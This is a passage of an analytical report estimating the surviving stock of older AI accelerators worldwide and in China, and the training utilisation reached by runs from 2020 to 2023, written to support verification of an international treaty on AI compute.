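- **From late 2023:** Legal sales of this generation ended. China's share of NVIDIA's data-center revenue had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024, as reported by Lim (2024), in *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’*.

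Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s sold before the controls. The sales figures in the previous section imply that NVIDIA had sold about 1.4 million by the end of August 2022, so China's share would be 140,000 to 290,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives 197,789, or 14% of the 1.4 million.

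NVIDIA's August 2022 warning to investors allows a rough check on China's share of A100s. The company said the order put up to $400 million of expected Chinese sales at risk in a single quarter, enough to buy 27,000 to 40,000 A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 each. NVIDIA was then selling about 190,000 a quarter worldwide, which puts China's share at 14% to 21%. The true share could be lower, because some of the money may have been for H100s or complete servers.

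ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 121,000 A800s, or 38,000 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA has never published A800 revenue, so Epoch AI started from China's 19% share of data-center sales while the chip was legal to sell there, then divided that revenue between the A800 and H800. The result is uncertain. For the second quarter of 2023 alone, Epoch AI estimates sales of 26,000 A800s, with a range of 20,000 to 34,000. The combined total for both chips looks about right, because they would have cost roughly $4.9 billion at Epoch AI's prices, and Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies spent $5 billion on them in 2023.

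Legal purchases of A100s and A800s total 319,000 by the central estimate, with a range of about 265,000 to 410,000. If these chips have survived at the same rate as A100s worldwide (1.7 million of 2.0 million), about 270,000 still work.

Smuggling adds a smaller number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 AI chips into China in 2024, of which about 17%, or 29,000, were A100s. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was 136,000 chips, of which about a third, or 45,000, were A100s. By 2025 smugglers had moved toward Blackwell chips, since the risk of smuggling gives them good reason to choose the most valuable hardware.

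Few of these A100s appear in documented cases. Epoch AI compiled allegations covering about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, and the cases it labels as A100s involve 400, 60 and 6 chips. The estimate of tens of thousands therefore depends on assumptions about what share of the chips smuggled undetected were A100s. Adding 30,000 working smuggled chips to the legal purchases brings China's total to about 300,000, or 95,000 H100-equivalents.

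The V100 estimate is even rougher. If China received a fifth of the world's V100s, it would have about 60,000 of the 300,000 that still work.

These estimates could be too low. The research firm IDC, as cited by Pilz and colleagues, put China's total 16-bit computing power at 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2022. NVIDIA had about 90% of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so its share would be about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The 226,000 A100s and A800s that China had probably bought by then account for only 0.7 × 10²⁰, and its V100s for perhaps another 0.1 or 0.2 × 10²⁰. The remaining gap is equivalent to more than 400,000 A100s.

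Most of that gap probably comes from differing definitions. Small inference cards and gaming cards also perform 16-bit arithmetic, and Pilz and colleagues warn that not all of IDC's total would meet their definition of an AI supercomputer. An extra 400,000 A100s would also mean that China had bought nearly half of those sold before the controls, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's warning to investors. But the Chinese stock could plausibly be tens of thousands of chips larger than the sales estimates imply.

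Chips in China are also the hardest to locate. Pilz and colleagues found only 2,000 A800s and H800s in confirmed systems, under 1% of the 237,500 that ChinaTalk estimates were sold. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in 2022, after the United States imposed trade restrictions on several Chinese supercomputing centers.

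### Europe, the Gulf, India and Russia

The State of AI Report's list contains 15,568 A100s in Europe, nearly 90% of them in Leonardo. Europe has more than a third of the A100s on the list, mainly because its governments report so openly. In the broader dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the European Union had 50,000 H100-equivalents of all chip types in March 2025, compared with 850,000 in the United States. If Europe had 5% of the world's A100s, roughly its share of computing power in that dataset, it would own about 85,000.

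The list includes no A100 clusters in the Gulf, India or Russia. The Gulf and Indian systems on it use newer chips, such as 8,192 H100s at the Indian cloud company Yotta and 2,800 Hopper chips at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Large-scale buying in both places seems to have begun after the A100's peak years, so their stocks of older chips are probably small. Russia is under US export controls on these chips, so any it has would have been bought earlier or smuggled in, and there is no comparable basis for estimating how many it has.

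### The resale market

Used and smuggled chips are traded openly in China, where selling export-controlled hardware is not illegal. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers who reported how much stock they had claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and two sellers could easily have advertised the same chips.

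Newspaper investigations compiled by Epoch AI describe a similar market. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer who wanted several thousand old chips might therefore need only a few dealers.

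These reports cover only China and mostly concern newer chips. No similar survey exists for used A100s and V100s in other countries. Dealers probably hold few chips at any moment compared with cloud providers, but resale matters more than you would expect from the size of their stock, because each sale can move a chip from an owner with detailed records to one with none.

### Why the missing chips lean toward small holdings

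Researchers find large clusters more easily than small ones. Pilz and colleagues' dataset includes only systems with at least 1% of the computing power of the leading machine at the time. In mid-2022, that threshold equaled the 16-bit speed of about 460 A100s. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring groups of chips that exceed 16 H100-equivalents, or about 51 A100s. A cluster of 100 or 200 A100s could therefore be too small for the dataset but large enough to fall under the treaty.

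Small clusters are therefore over-represented among the chips that have not been located. Suppose that large and small clusters each hold half a million chips, and that a search finds 30% of the chips in large clusters and 2% of those in small ones. The search would miss 350,000 chips in large clusters and 490,000 in small ones, so small clusters would hold half of all the chips but 58% of those it missed.

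Pilz and colleagues also missed much of the largest fleets, finding 43% of Meta's reported H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. A government that wanted Google's chips would know to ask Google, but if several thousand firms each had a few dozen chips, it would first have to find the owners.

### Which chips a government could gather quickly

A government can gather chips quickly if it has the legal power to take or redirect them and a few owners hold them at large sites. By that standard, the largest US fleets and the public supercomputers are the easiest to gather. They are also the hardest to hide, because inspectors would know to look there and cloud customers would notice if their rented chips disappeared. Scattered chips are easier to leave off a declaration but take longer to gather.

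The table gives central estimates of working chips at the end of 2026. The figure for smaller holders outside China is 1.7 million minus the other A100 rows, so any error in those rows also affects it.

| Holder | Estimated chips | H100-equivalents | Could the owner's government gather them quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google | 800,000 A100s | 250,000 | Yes for sites in the US; harder for those abroad |
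| Public supercomputers outside China (located chips only) | 26,000 A100s | 8,000 | Yes |
| Smaller clouds, AI developers, universities, ordinary companies and dealers outside China | 570,000 A100s | 180,000 | Only the larger clouds; the rest would take a long search |
| Chinese owners | 300,000 A100s and A800s | 95,000 | Probably, where large companies or state bodies hold them; slowly for smuggled and resold chips |
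| Chinese owners | 60,000 V100s | 8,000 | Unclear, since few have been located |
| V100 owners outside China | 240,000 V100s | 30,000 | Only those still in large clusters or public storage |

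## Older accelerators from Google, AMD, Huawei and others

In the A100's era, Google and Amazon designed accelerators for their own data centers, Huawei and Cambricon designed them in China, and AMD, Intel and the British company Graphcore sold alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. The surviving chips probably add about 160,000 H100-equivalents to the 570,000 estimated for V100s and A100s, although the true figure could be anywhere from 80,000 to nearly 500,000. In the central estimate, Google and Amazon own roughly four-fifths of this added compute, which limits who could hide these chips.

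### What makes a chip usable in secret

To train a model in a hidden facility, a state has to obtain chips, program them and connect them in large numbers. NVIDIA's chips suit this well because the company sold them worldwide, most AI researchers know its software, and owners can link its servers with standard network equipment.

Chips that were never sold are much harder to divert. No one can buy them from dealers, and only a government with power over their owner could conceal them. Google and Amazon were the only owners of their accelerators in 2023, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024). Cloud customers could rent time on the chips but never possessed them.

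Every accelerator needs a compiler, a program that translates a model into instructions for that chip. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the importance of a good compiler with one of Google's recommendation models, which went through 43 versions in five years and ran on five of the company's chips. If a chip's designer stops maintaining the compiler, the last version will still work for the models it handled before, but the chip's owners would have to add support for newer kinds of model themselves.

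Some chips also depend on a network built for a particular system. A buyer who acquired a few hundred of them would need the matching boards, switches and cables.

### Google's TPUs

Google calls its accelerators tensor processing units, or TPUs. It deployed the TPU v2 in 2017, the v3 in 2018 and the v4 in 2020. The v4 has a peak 16-bit speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.28 H100-equivalents, and 32 GB of memory. The v3 reaches 123 trillion FLOP/s (0.12 H100-equivalents) and also has 32 GB. The v2 reaches about 46 trillion FLOP/s (0.05 H100-equivalents) and has 16 GB.

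The TPU v4 has outperformed Nvidia's A100 in some training tests, even though the A100's peak speed is 13% higher. Jouppi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In systems of about 4,100 chips, v4s trained a language model 1.15 times as fast as A100s and an image classifier 1.67 times as fast.

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has. By early 2023 it had deployed "dozens" of v4 supercomputers with 4,096 chips each. If "dozens" means 24 to 96, that is 98,000 to 393,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks v4 production ended around mid-2023, so the final number was probably somewhat higher.

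The research firm TechInsights gave a much larger estimate, telling CRN that Google shipped 2 million TPUs in 2023. That total covers all versions, and the v4's share might be 800,000 at most, because on Epoch AI's timeline it was the main product for only the first few months of the year. The 2 million figure also looks high. At Epoch AI's estimated prices of $2,700 to $3,400 per chip, Google would have spent $5.4 billion to $6.8 billion, not far below the $7 billion to $7.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for 2024.

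TechInsights may count small chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Its figure of 3.8 million NVIDIA data-center GPUs in 2023 would mean an average price of about $10,000, while an H100 cost around $30,000 that year.

A range of 100,000 to 1 million v4s covers these possibilities. The central estimate is 400,000, at the top of the range implied by "dozens". If they have survived as well as the A100s, about 340,000 still work, equivalent to 95,000 H100s.

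The number of TPU v2s and v3s is unknown but probably matters little. Google built the v2 into systems of 256 chips and the v3 into systems of 1,024. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google did not have enough v3s to train large language models in a reasonable time, and that the v3's fixed network made such models hard to divide among chips.

#### PaLM and the v4's network

Google's best-documented run on the v4 used 6,144 chips to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Jouppi and colleagues report that the run sustained 57.8% of the hardware's peak speed over 50 days, which would come to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

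The useful amount of training was smaller. A model of this kind needs about six FLOP per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. PaLM's 780 billion tokens therefore required:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Running 6,144 v4s at peak speed for 50 days would give 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the useful share was at most about 35%, the same as in the reference run. The 57.8% figure includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, and interruptions probably explain much of the remaining gap.

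Copper cables connect the 64 v4s in a rack, which can work by itself. To build a full supercomputer, Google joins 64 racks through 48 optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light between fibers. Jouppi and colleagues simulated replacing these switches with InfiniBand, a network technology common in NVIDIA clusters. The chips combined their results 1.8 to 2.4 times slower, but the researchers estimate that overall training might slow by as little as 10%. They also warn that the mixed network would be harder to program.

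Google could probably move TPU v4 racks to another site without the optical switches. One rack has the computing power of 17.8 H100s, just over the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored chips. A full system of 4,096 chips would perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run, more than three times their limit for a single training run.

Hiding those chips would require Google's cooperation, and in practice only the US government could compel it. Inspectors would know where to start, because in 2023 all the v4s Google rented to cloud customers were in Oklahoma. Epoch AI expects TPU sales to outside companies such as Anthropic to begin in 2026, but v4 production ended long before then.

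### Amazon's first Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon designed Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference. According to Epoch AI, Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's rated speed, and the first Trainium and the second Inferentia each have about 30% of Trainium2's. The two older chips are therefore worth about 0.2 H100-equivalents each. The first Trainium has 32 GB of memory.

Many chips with these older designs were made recently. Production of the first Trainium peaked in mid-2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI infers from the same firm's data that Amazon made about 200,000 of its older accelerators that year. An estimate by another firm, Omdia, implies about 1 million. These figures are equivalent to 40,000 to 200,000 H100s for 2024 alone. The lower figure seems more likely, because Omdia gave only a combined total for all Amazon's accelerators and may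 have assumed that more of them were Trainium2s.

Amazon's earlier production is unknown but limited. TechInsights estimated that all makers other than NVIDIA and Google, including Amazon, shipped a combined 500,000 data-center accelerators in 2023.

There is less evidence that these chips suit very large training runs. Epoch AI knows of no report that Anthropic, the main outside user of Amazon's accelerators, has used any Amazon chip older than Trainium2. As with TPUs, a government would need the owner's help to hide the chips.

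### Huawei's Ascend 910

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019 with a 16-bit speed of 256 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.26 H100-equivalents, according to an announcement by MindSpore (2019), Huawei's AI software project. It has 32 GB of memory, the same as the larger-memory version of the V100. Unlike the American companies' in-house chips, it could end up in a reserve that China controls.

The name "Ascend 910" causes confusion because Huawei later sold different chips as the 910B and 910C. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Huawei rates the 910B series up to 80 trillion FLOP/s faster than the original, and that most versions have more memory. According to a 2025 report, Huawei acquired 2 million "Ascend 910" chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2024. These cannot have been the original 2019 model, because TSMC stopped making that model's main component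 in September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

Production of the Ascend 910 lasted only about a year, and no reliable count exists. A rough ceiling can be calculated from IDC's estimate of China's computing power at the end of 2022. If NVIDIA supplied 90% of the total, other makers supplied 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Even if all of that came from Ascend 910s, there would be about 100,000 of them, or 26,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that NVIDIA's market share equals its share of computing power, which may be wrong. A working stock of 40,000 chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, is a guess within that ceiling.

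Huawei has shown that the chips can work together to train large models. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe training a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters on 2,048 Ascend 910s. Storing the model took about 750 GB, so they had to divide it among many chips. They later cut the cluster to 1,024 chips to free the rest for other experiments. The model was still improving when training ended. In the reference run, 2,048 of these chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

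A second run was much less efficient. In *PanGu-Σ*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) report training a model with 1.085 trillion parameters on only 512 Ascend 910s over about 100 days. The model is sparse, so each token uses only a small part of it, but the team estimated that keeping everything in the accelerators' memory would still take more than 1,000 chips. They moved some of the data to the memory of the servers' ordinary processors, which reduced the number of chips needed but required slow transfers between the two.

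Ren and colleagues report a speed of 69,905 tokens a second. At that rate the 329 billion training tokens would take about 54 days, so slower phases and interruptions must have used up nearly half of the 100 days. If each token used about 13 billion parameters, the size of the middle version of PanGu-α, utilisation at the reported speed was:

(6 × 13 billion × 69,905) ÷ (512 × 2.56 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4%

The whole run would then be about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, far less than the 4.0 × 10²³ the same chips would perform in the reference run. PanGu-Σ shows that a small cluster can hold a very large sparse model, but a state trying to get the most training out of hidden chips would probably choose a smaller model.

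Software is unlikely to be the main obstacle for China. Both teams used Huawei's MindSpore, and Huawei still develops the Ascend line. Air Street Press projects that 213 research papers will mention the Ascend 910 in 2026, up from 137 in 2025, though some may refer to newer versions of the chip.

### AMD's MI100 and MI250X

AMD introduced the MI100 in 2020 and the MI250X in late 2021. The MI100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 185 trillion FLOP/s (0.19 H100-equivalents) and 32 GB of memory. The MI250X reaches 383 trillion (0.39) and has 128 GB, so it exceeds the A100 on both measures.

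Most of the MI250Xs that are easy to locate are in two public supercomputers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has about 38,000, and LUMI, in Finland, has about 12,000. Together, these chips amount to 19,000 H100-equivalents. Total sales are unknown, but Epoch AI assumes that the MI250X brought in only a small share of AMD's accelerator revenue by early 2024.

These chips can train language models. Researchers used 512 of the chips in LUMI to train Poro, a model with 34 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. AMD's software is largely open source, so a state could maintain its own copy. Frontier alone would perform 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the reference run, 44 times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. But Frontier, like the public machines with NVIDIA chips, would be hard to hide before it closed.

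### Graphcore, Intel and Cambricon

Peak speed is a misleading measure of Graphcore's second-generation chip. The chip peaks at 250 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.25 H100-equivalents, but has only 900 MB of fast on-chip memory and no high-bandwidth memory beside it. Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU v4, whose peak speed is only 10% higher, was 4.3 to 4.5 times as fast in systems of equal size. Graphcore's largest system in the benchmark had 256 chips.

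Intel's first Gaudi has 32 GB of memory and built-in Ethernet ports, so owners could connect the chips with ordinary network equipment. But few customers bought Gaudi chips, and Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for the whole line. Intel's plans for 2025 implied a price of roughly $13,000 per chip. At that price, meeting the 2024 target would have meant selling fewer than 40,000 chips, most of them probably newer models.

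Cambricon sold the Siyuan 290 and 370 before its more successful 590. Epoch AI considers the older two a negligible part of the installed base. Cambricon shipped only about 25,000 units of the 590 in 2024, so the earlier chips probably numbered in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

Few people still seem to use older chips from Graphcore, Cambricon or Habana, the Intel subsidiary behind Gaudi. Air Street Press projects that 40 papers will mention Graphcore in 2026, 33 will mention Cambricon and 24 will mention Habana.

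### Which families matter

Google's TPU v4s and Amazon's older chips are numerous enough to change the estimated world total. A treaty could cover most of them through declarations by these two American companies, backed by inspections. Graphcore, Gaudi and early Cambricon chips are too few to affect the estimate.

| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Memory | Estimated working chips | Total H100-equivalents | Main holders |
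|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 32 GB | 340,000 (range 85,000 to 850,000) | 95,000 | Google |
| TPU v2 and v3 | 0.05 and 0.12 | 16 and 32 GB | Unknown | Probably small | Google |
| First Trainium, second Inferentia | About 0.2 | 32 GB | 200,000 to 1 million | 40,000 to 200,000 | Amazon |
| MI250X | 0.39 | 128 GB | 50,000 located | 19,000 | Public supercomputers |
| MI100 | 0.19 | 32 GB | Unknown | Probably small | Unknown |
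| Ascend 910 | 0.26 | 32 GB | 40,000 (a guess; at most about 100,000) | 10,000 | Huawei and its Chinese customers |
| Graphcore, second generation | 0.25 | 0.9 GB | Unknown | Negligible | Unknown |
| First Gaudi; Siyuan 290 and 370 | No reliable figure | 32 GB (Gaudi) | Unknown | Negligible | Unknown |

The Ascend 910 adds little to the total, since the estimated stock has only about a tenth of the computing power of China's A100s and A800s. It deserves more attention than that share suggests because Huawei's own sales records may be the only good evidence of where the chips went, and inspectors would need China's cooperation to see them.

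## What the training runs of 2020 to 2023 show

The reference run assumes that old chips can sustain 35% of their peak speed for 100 days. Developers trained many of the leading language models of 2020 to 2023 on V100s and A100s, and several published enough detail to test the 35% figure. Over whole runs, A100s did useful work at about 20% to 48% of peak speed. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the A100, though probably a little high for the V100.

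### Two ways of counting utilisation

Published utilisation figures are not all comparable, because some, like Google's 57.8% for PaLM, include work that the chips repeated to save memory. This typically raises the count from six FLOP per parameter per token to about eight, so a chip that runs at 48% of peak speed on the higher count does useful work at 36%. The percentages below leave out repeated work unless the text says otherwise.

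Papers also tend to report a cluster's speed while training is going well. For a treaty, the more relevant figure is the useful work done over the whole run, including days when chips were broken or idle.

### BLOOM, worked backwards

The best run for this calculation is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience research collaboration trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the run took about 3.5 months on 384 A100s and used 1,082,990 compute hours. The model processed 366 billion tokens, so:

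- Useful work: 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP
- Work possible at peak speed: 1,082,990 hours × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Utilisation: 3.9 × 10²³ ÷ 1.2 × 10²⁴ ≈ 32%

The 384 chips could not have used that many hours in 3.5 months. The total fits much better if it includes the 32 A100s in the team's four spare servers. Excluding the spares, utilisation was about 34%. A hidden facility would need spares too, so 32%, which includes them, is the fairer figure.

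BLOOM's training lost little time to interruptions. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically and the team saved its progress every three hours. A software bug and full disks caused the longest stoppages, which lasted five to ten hours.

### OPT-175B, the worst documented case

Meta had much more trouble training OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was trained on 992 A100s at up to 147 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 47% of peak. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team swapped out more than 100 servers. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

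*OPT 175B*, a technical note based partly on Meta's training logbook, puts the run's total compute at 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. The run lasted 63 calendar days, although one of its leaders has said 56. From these figures, the note calculates that the cluster was working only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the calculation uses the cluster's best speed, and some of the time counted as idle could have been spent running more slowly.

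OPT's reported total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP almost certainly includes repeated calculations. A 2021 formula from NVIDIA researchers that counts them gives exactly this total for a model of OPT's dimensions trained on 300 billion tokens. The useful work was about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which means a utilisation of 19% over 63 days or 21% over 56 days.

Besides the hardware problems, training became numerically unstable several times, and the team had to resume from an earlier saved version. But BLOOM's developers got about 1.6 times as much useful work from each A100 per day, which suggests that how a team runs its cluster can matter as much as the chip.

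### Larger A100 clusters

The formula comes from Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. They tested a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s and measured 163 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 52% of peak counting repeated work and 39% excluding it. They did not train the model to completion, but estimated that training on 450 billion tokens, which requires about 2.7 × 10²⁴ useful FLOP, would take 84 days, assuming no interruptions.

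Utilisation in the tests rose from 44% on 32 chips to 52% on 3,072 (both with repeated work), because the researchers also enlarged the model and the batch, the amount of text processed between updates to the model. Larger models give each chip bigger blocks of arithmetic to work on.

Adding chips to a training run without enlarging the batch makes each chip less efficient. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives speeds for a 530-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch size. Increasing the number of A100s from 2,240 to 3,360 reduced the speed per chip from 126 to 113 trillion FLOP/s. Excluding repeated work, utilisation fell from about 30% to 27%.

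Two later models achieved a higher share of their chips' peak performance. *LLaMA* (2023) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 2,048 A100s, each processing about 380 tokens a second. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 48% of peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49%, using a more detailed count. The 1.4 trillion training tokens required about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's figure of 21 days is the number of tokens divided by the speed, so it excludes any interruptions.

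Falcon-180B is the largest of these runs with a published chip count. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. This took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a rented Amazon cluster of up to 4,096 A100s. These were the cheaper 40 GB version, and each had a quarter of the network speed that chips have in the best A100 clusters.

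Weights & Biases' *Falcon 180B* reports that the run took around 7 million GPU hours. That implies 48% utilisation and at least 71 days of training, since the cluster may have been below full size for part of the run. The GPU-hour figure is second-hand and rounded, and may not include all stoppages. The Falcon team does not give the total number of interruptions, but attributes most hardware failures to A100s with corrupted memory. The team also had to restart from an earlier point after each of nine sudden jumps in the model's error.

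Better software explains part of the improvement since OPT. The Falcon team used FlashAttention, which calculates one part of the model with much less memory, and so avoided most of the repeated work. A state using A100s today would have the same advantage.

The highest utilisation, about 55%, was on an even larger cluster. *MegaScale* (2024), by engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reports this figure for 12,288 chips of the A100's generation training a 175-billion-parameter model. It measures speed, but a longer run on the same number of chips had more than 100 failures in several weeks.

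### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI has published much less about its own runs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) says that OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on V100s in a Microsoft cluster, but it does not give the number of chips, the duration or any interruptions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Narayanan and colleagues say GPT-3's training run used roughly 10,000 GPUs. They estimate that a single V100 would need 288 years to train the model, which implies 35 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 28% of the chip's peak. At that speed, 10,000 V100s would have finished in about 11 days. The real run could have taken longer, because the single-chip estimate leaves out the time chips spend waiting for each other.

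Even the basic figures for GPT-4 are unofficial. The usual estimate of its training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and leaks describe a cluster of around 25,000 A100s. The Falcon team writes that GPT-4 "allegedly" used four to five times as much compute as Falcon-180B, which would be 1.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The reported numbers are at least consistent with each other. At 35% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 85 days. The numbers also fit Falcon-180B's training run. A cluster six times the size of the one used for Falcon-180B, running as efficiently for the same 71 days, would have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

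### Testing the 35% assumption

| Run | Chips | Duration | Useful FLOP | Utilisation | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 10,000 V100s | Not published; 11 days at 28% | 3.1 × 10²³ | 28% (estimate for one chip) | Not published |
| Trillion-parameter test | 3,072 A100s | Short test; 84 days projected | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (projected) | 39% while running | Not applicable |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 56 to 63 days | 3.2 × 10²³ | 19% to 21% | About 105 restarts after hardware failures |
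| BLOOM | 384 A100s and 32 spares | About 3.5 months | 3.9 × 10²³ | 32% | 1 or 2 GPU failures a week |
| LLaMA-65B | 2,048 A100s | 21 days, calculated from speed | 5.5 × 10²³ | 48% while running | Not published |
| Falcon-180B | Up to 4,096 A100s | At least 71 days | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 48% | No total; 9 jumps in error |
| GPT-4 | About 25,000 A100s (leaked) | Not published; 85 days at 35% | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Not published | Not published |

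Of the runs here, only OPT-175B, BLOOM and Falcon-180B have utilisation figures that include periods when training was not going well. These figures average about 33%. A smaller run had similar utilisation. *CroissantLLM* (2024) describes training a French-English model on 240 A100s for 17 days at about 120 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 38% of peak counting repeated work and about 29% without it.

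A careful team with current software might reach 45% utilization on A100s in good condition, and a team with OPT's problems might get 20%. Over 100 days, one A100 would contribute between 5.4 × 10²⁰ and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 9.4 × 10²⁰ in the reference run. Some of the difference between teams comes from experience, which a state could gain by practising on declared chips.

There is less evidence for the V100. At GPT-3's estimated 28% utilization, a V100 would contribute 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth less than in the reference run. The difference barely changes the world totals because they are mostly A100s.

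### What the old runs leave open

Judging from these runs, A100s can almost certainly train a model on the scale of Falcon-180B, and they very likely trained GPT-4. The cluster reported for GPT-4 would equal about 1.5% of the A100s estimated to be still working, or 8% of those in China.

A much larger hidden reserve would go beyond this experience. No known training run has used 100,000 A100s, four times the number reported for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues list a much larger cluster of newer chips, xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Hopper chips in March 2025. But those chips have faster links and need fewer connections for the same computing power. Among older machines, Summit had slightly more V100s than the number of A100s reportedly used to train GPT-4, but scientists used such early systems mainly for research rather than large training runs.

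The chips were also young. The A100 first shipped in 2020, so none of those in the table could have been much more than three years old. Most surviving A100s will be over four years old by the end of 2026. The Falcon team could also rely on Amazon for different servers whenever it restarted training, while the operators of a secret facility would have only the spares they had set aside.

Finally, the published models in the table are all dense, which means they use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse, as PanGu-Σ was. BLOOM's developers did not consider a sparse design because there was no widely used software for training one at scale on GPUs. That software now exists, but the utilisation of dense models is only a rough guide to how well A100s would train sparse ones. Sparse models send more data between chips for each useful calculation, so their utilisation would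 probably be lower.

### What the same FLOP buys now

A hidden cluster could use better training methods than those of 2022. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, released 16 months later, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Falcon-180B scored 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, well below GPT-4's 86.5%. DeepSeek-R1 is stronger than the original GPT-4, especially in mathematics and programming, although it took about a fifth as much compute.

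In the reference run, about 4,200 A100s would perform as many FLOP as DeepSeek-R1 required. They might not be able to reproduce the model in 100 days, though, because DeepSeek used newer chips and did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 supports only for whole numbers.

Researchers call the decline in the compute needed for a given level of performance algorithmic progress. Their estimates of its speed vary widely:

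- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a single figure of about 3 times a year, also from 2024.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that match earlier ones with less compute. It finds reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10 times a year, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because there are few data points.

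Projections based on these rates diverge quickly. The table starts with GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and compounds each rate from the model's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026.

| Yearly improvement | Total reduction | FLOP for GPT-4's performance | A100s needed in the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 21,200 |
| 2 times | 14 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| 3 times | 65 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 330 |
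| 6 times | 900 | 2.2 × 10²² | 23 |
| 10 times | 6,300 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 3 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. Three A100s probably could not produce a model with GPT-4's broad knowledge in 100 days. Rapid gains on particular benchmarks may not carry over to everything a model can do. Developers can also train small models on the output of larger ones, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train those larger models. DeepSeek-R1's fivefold reduction in just under two years is about 2.4 times a year. The real rate was probably higher, because the model is better than GPT-4 and developers might have matched GPT-4 with even less compute.

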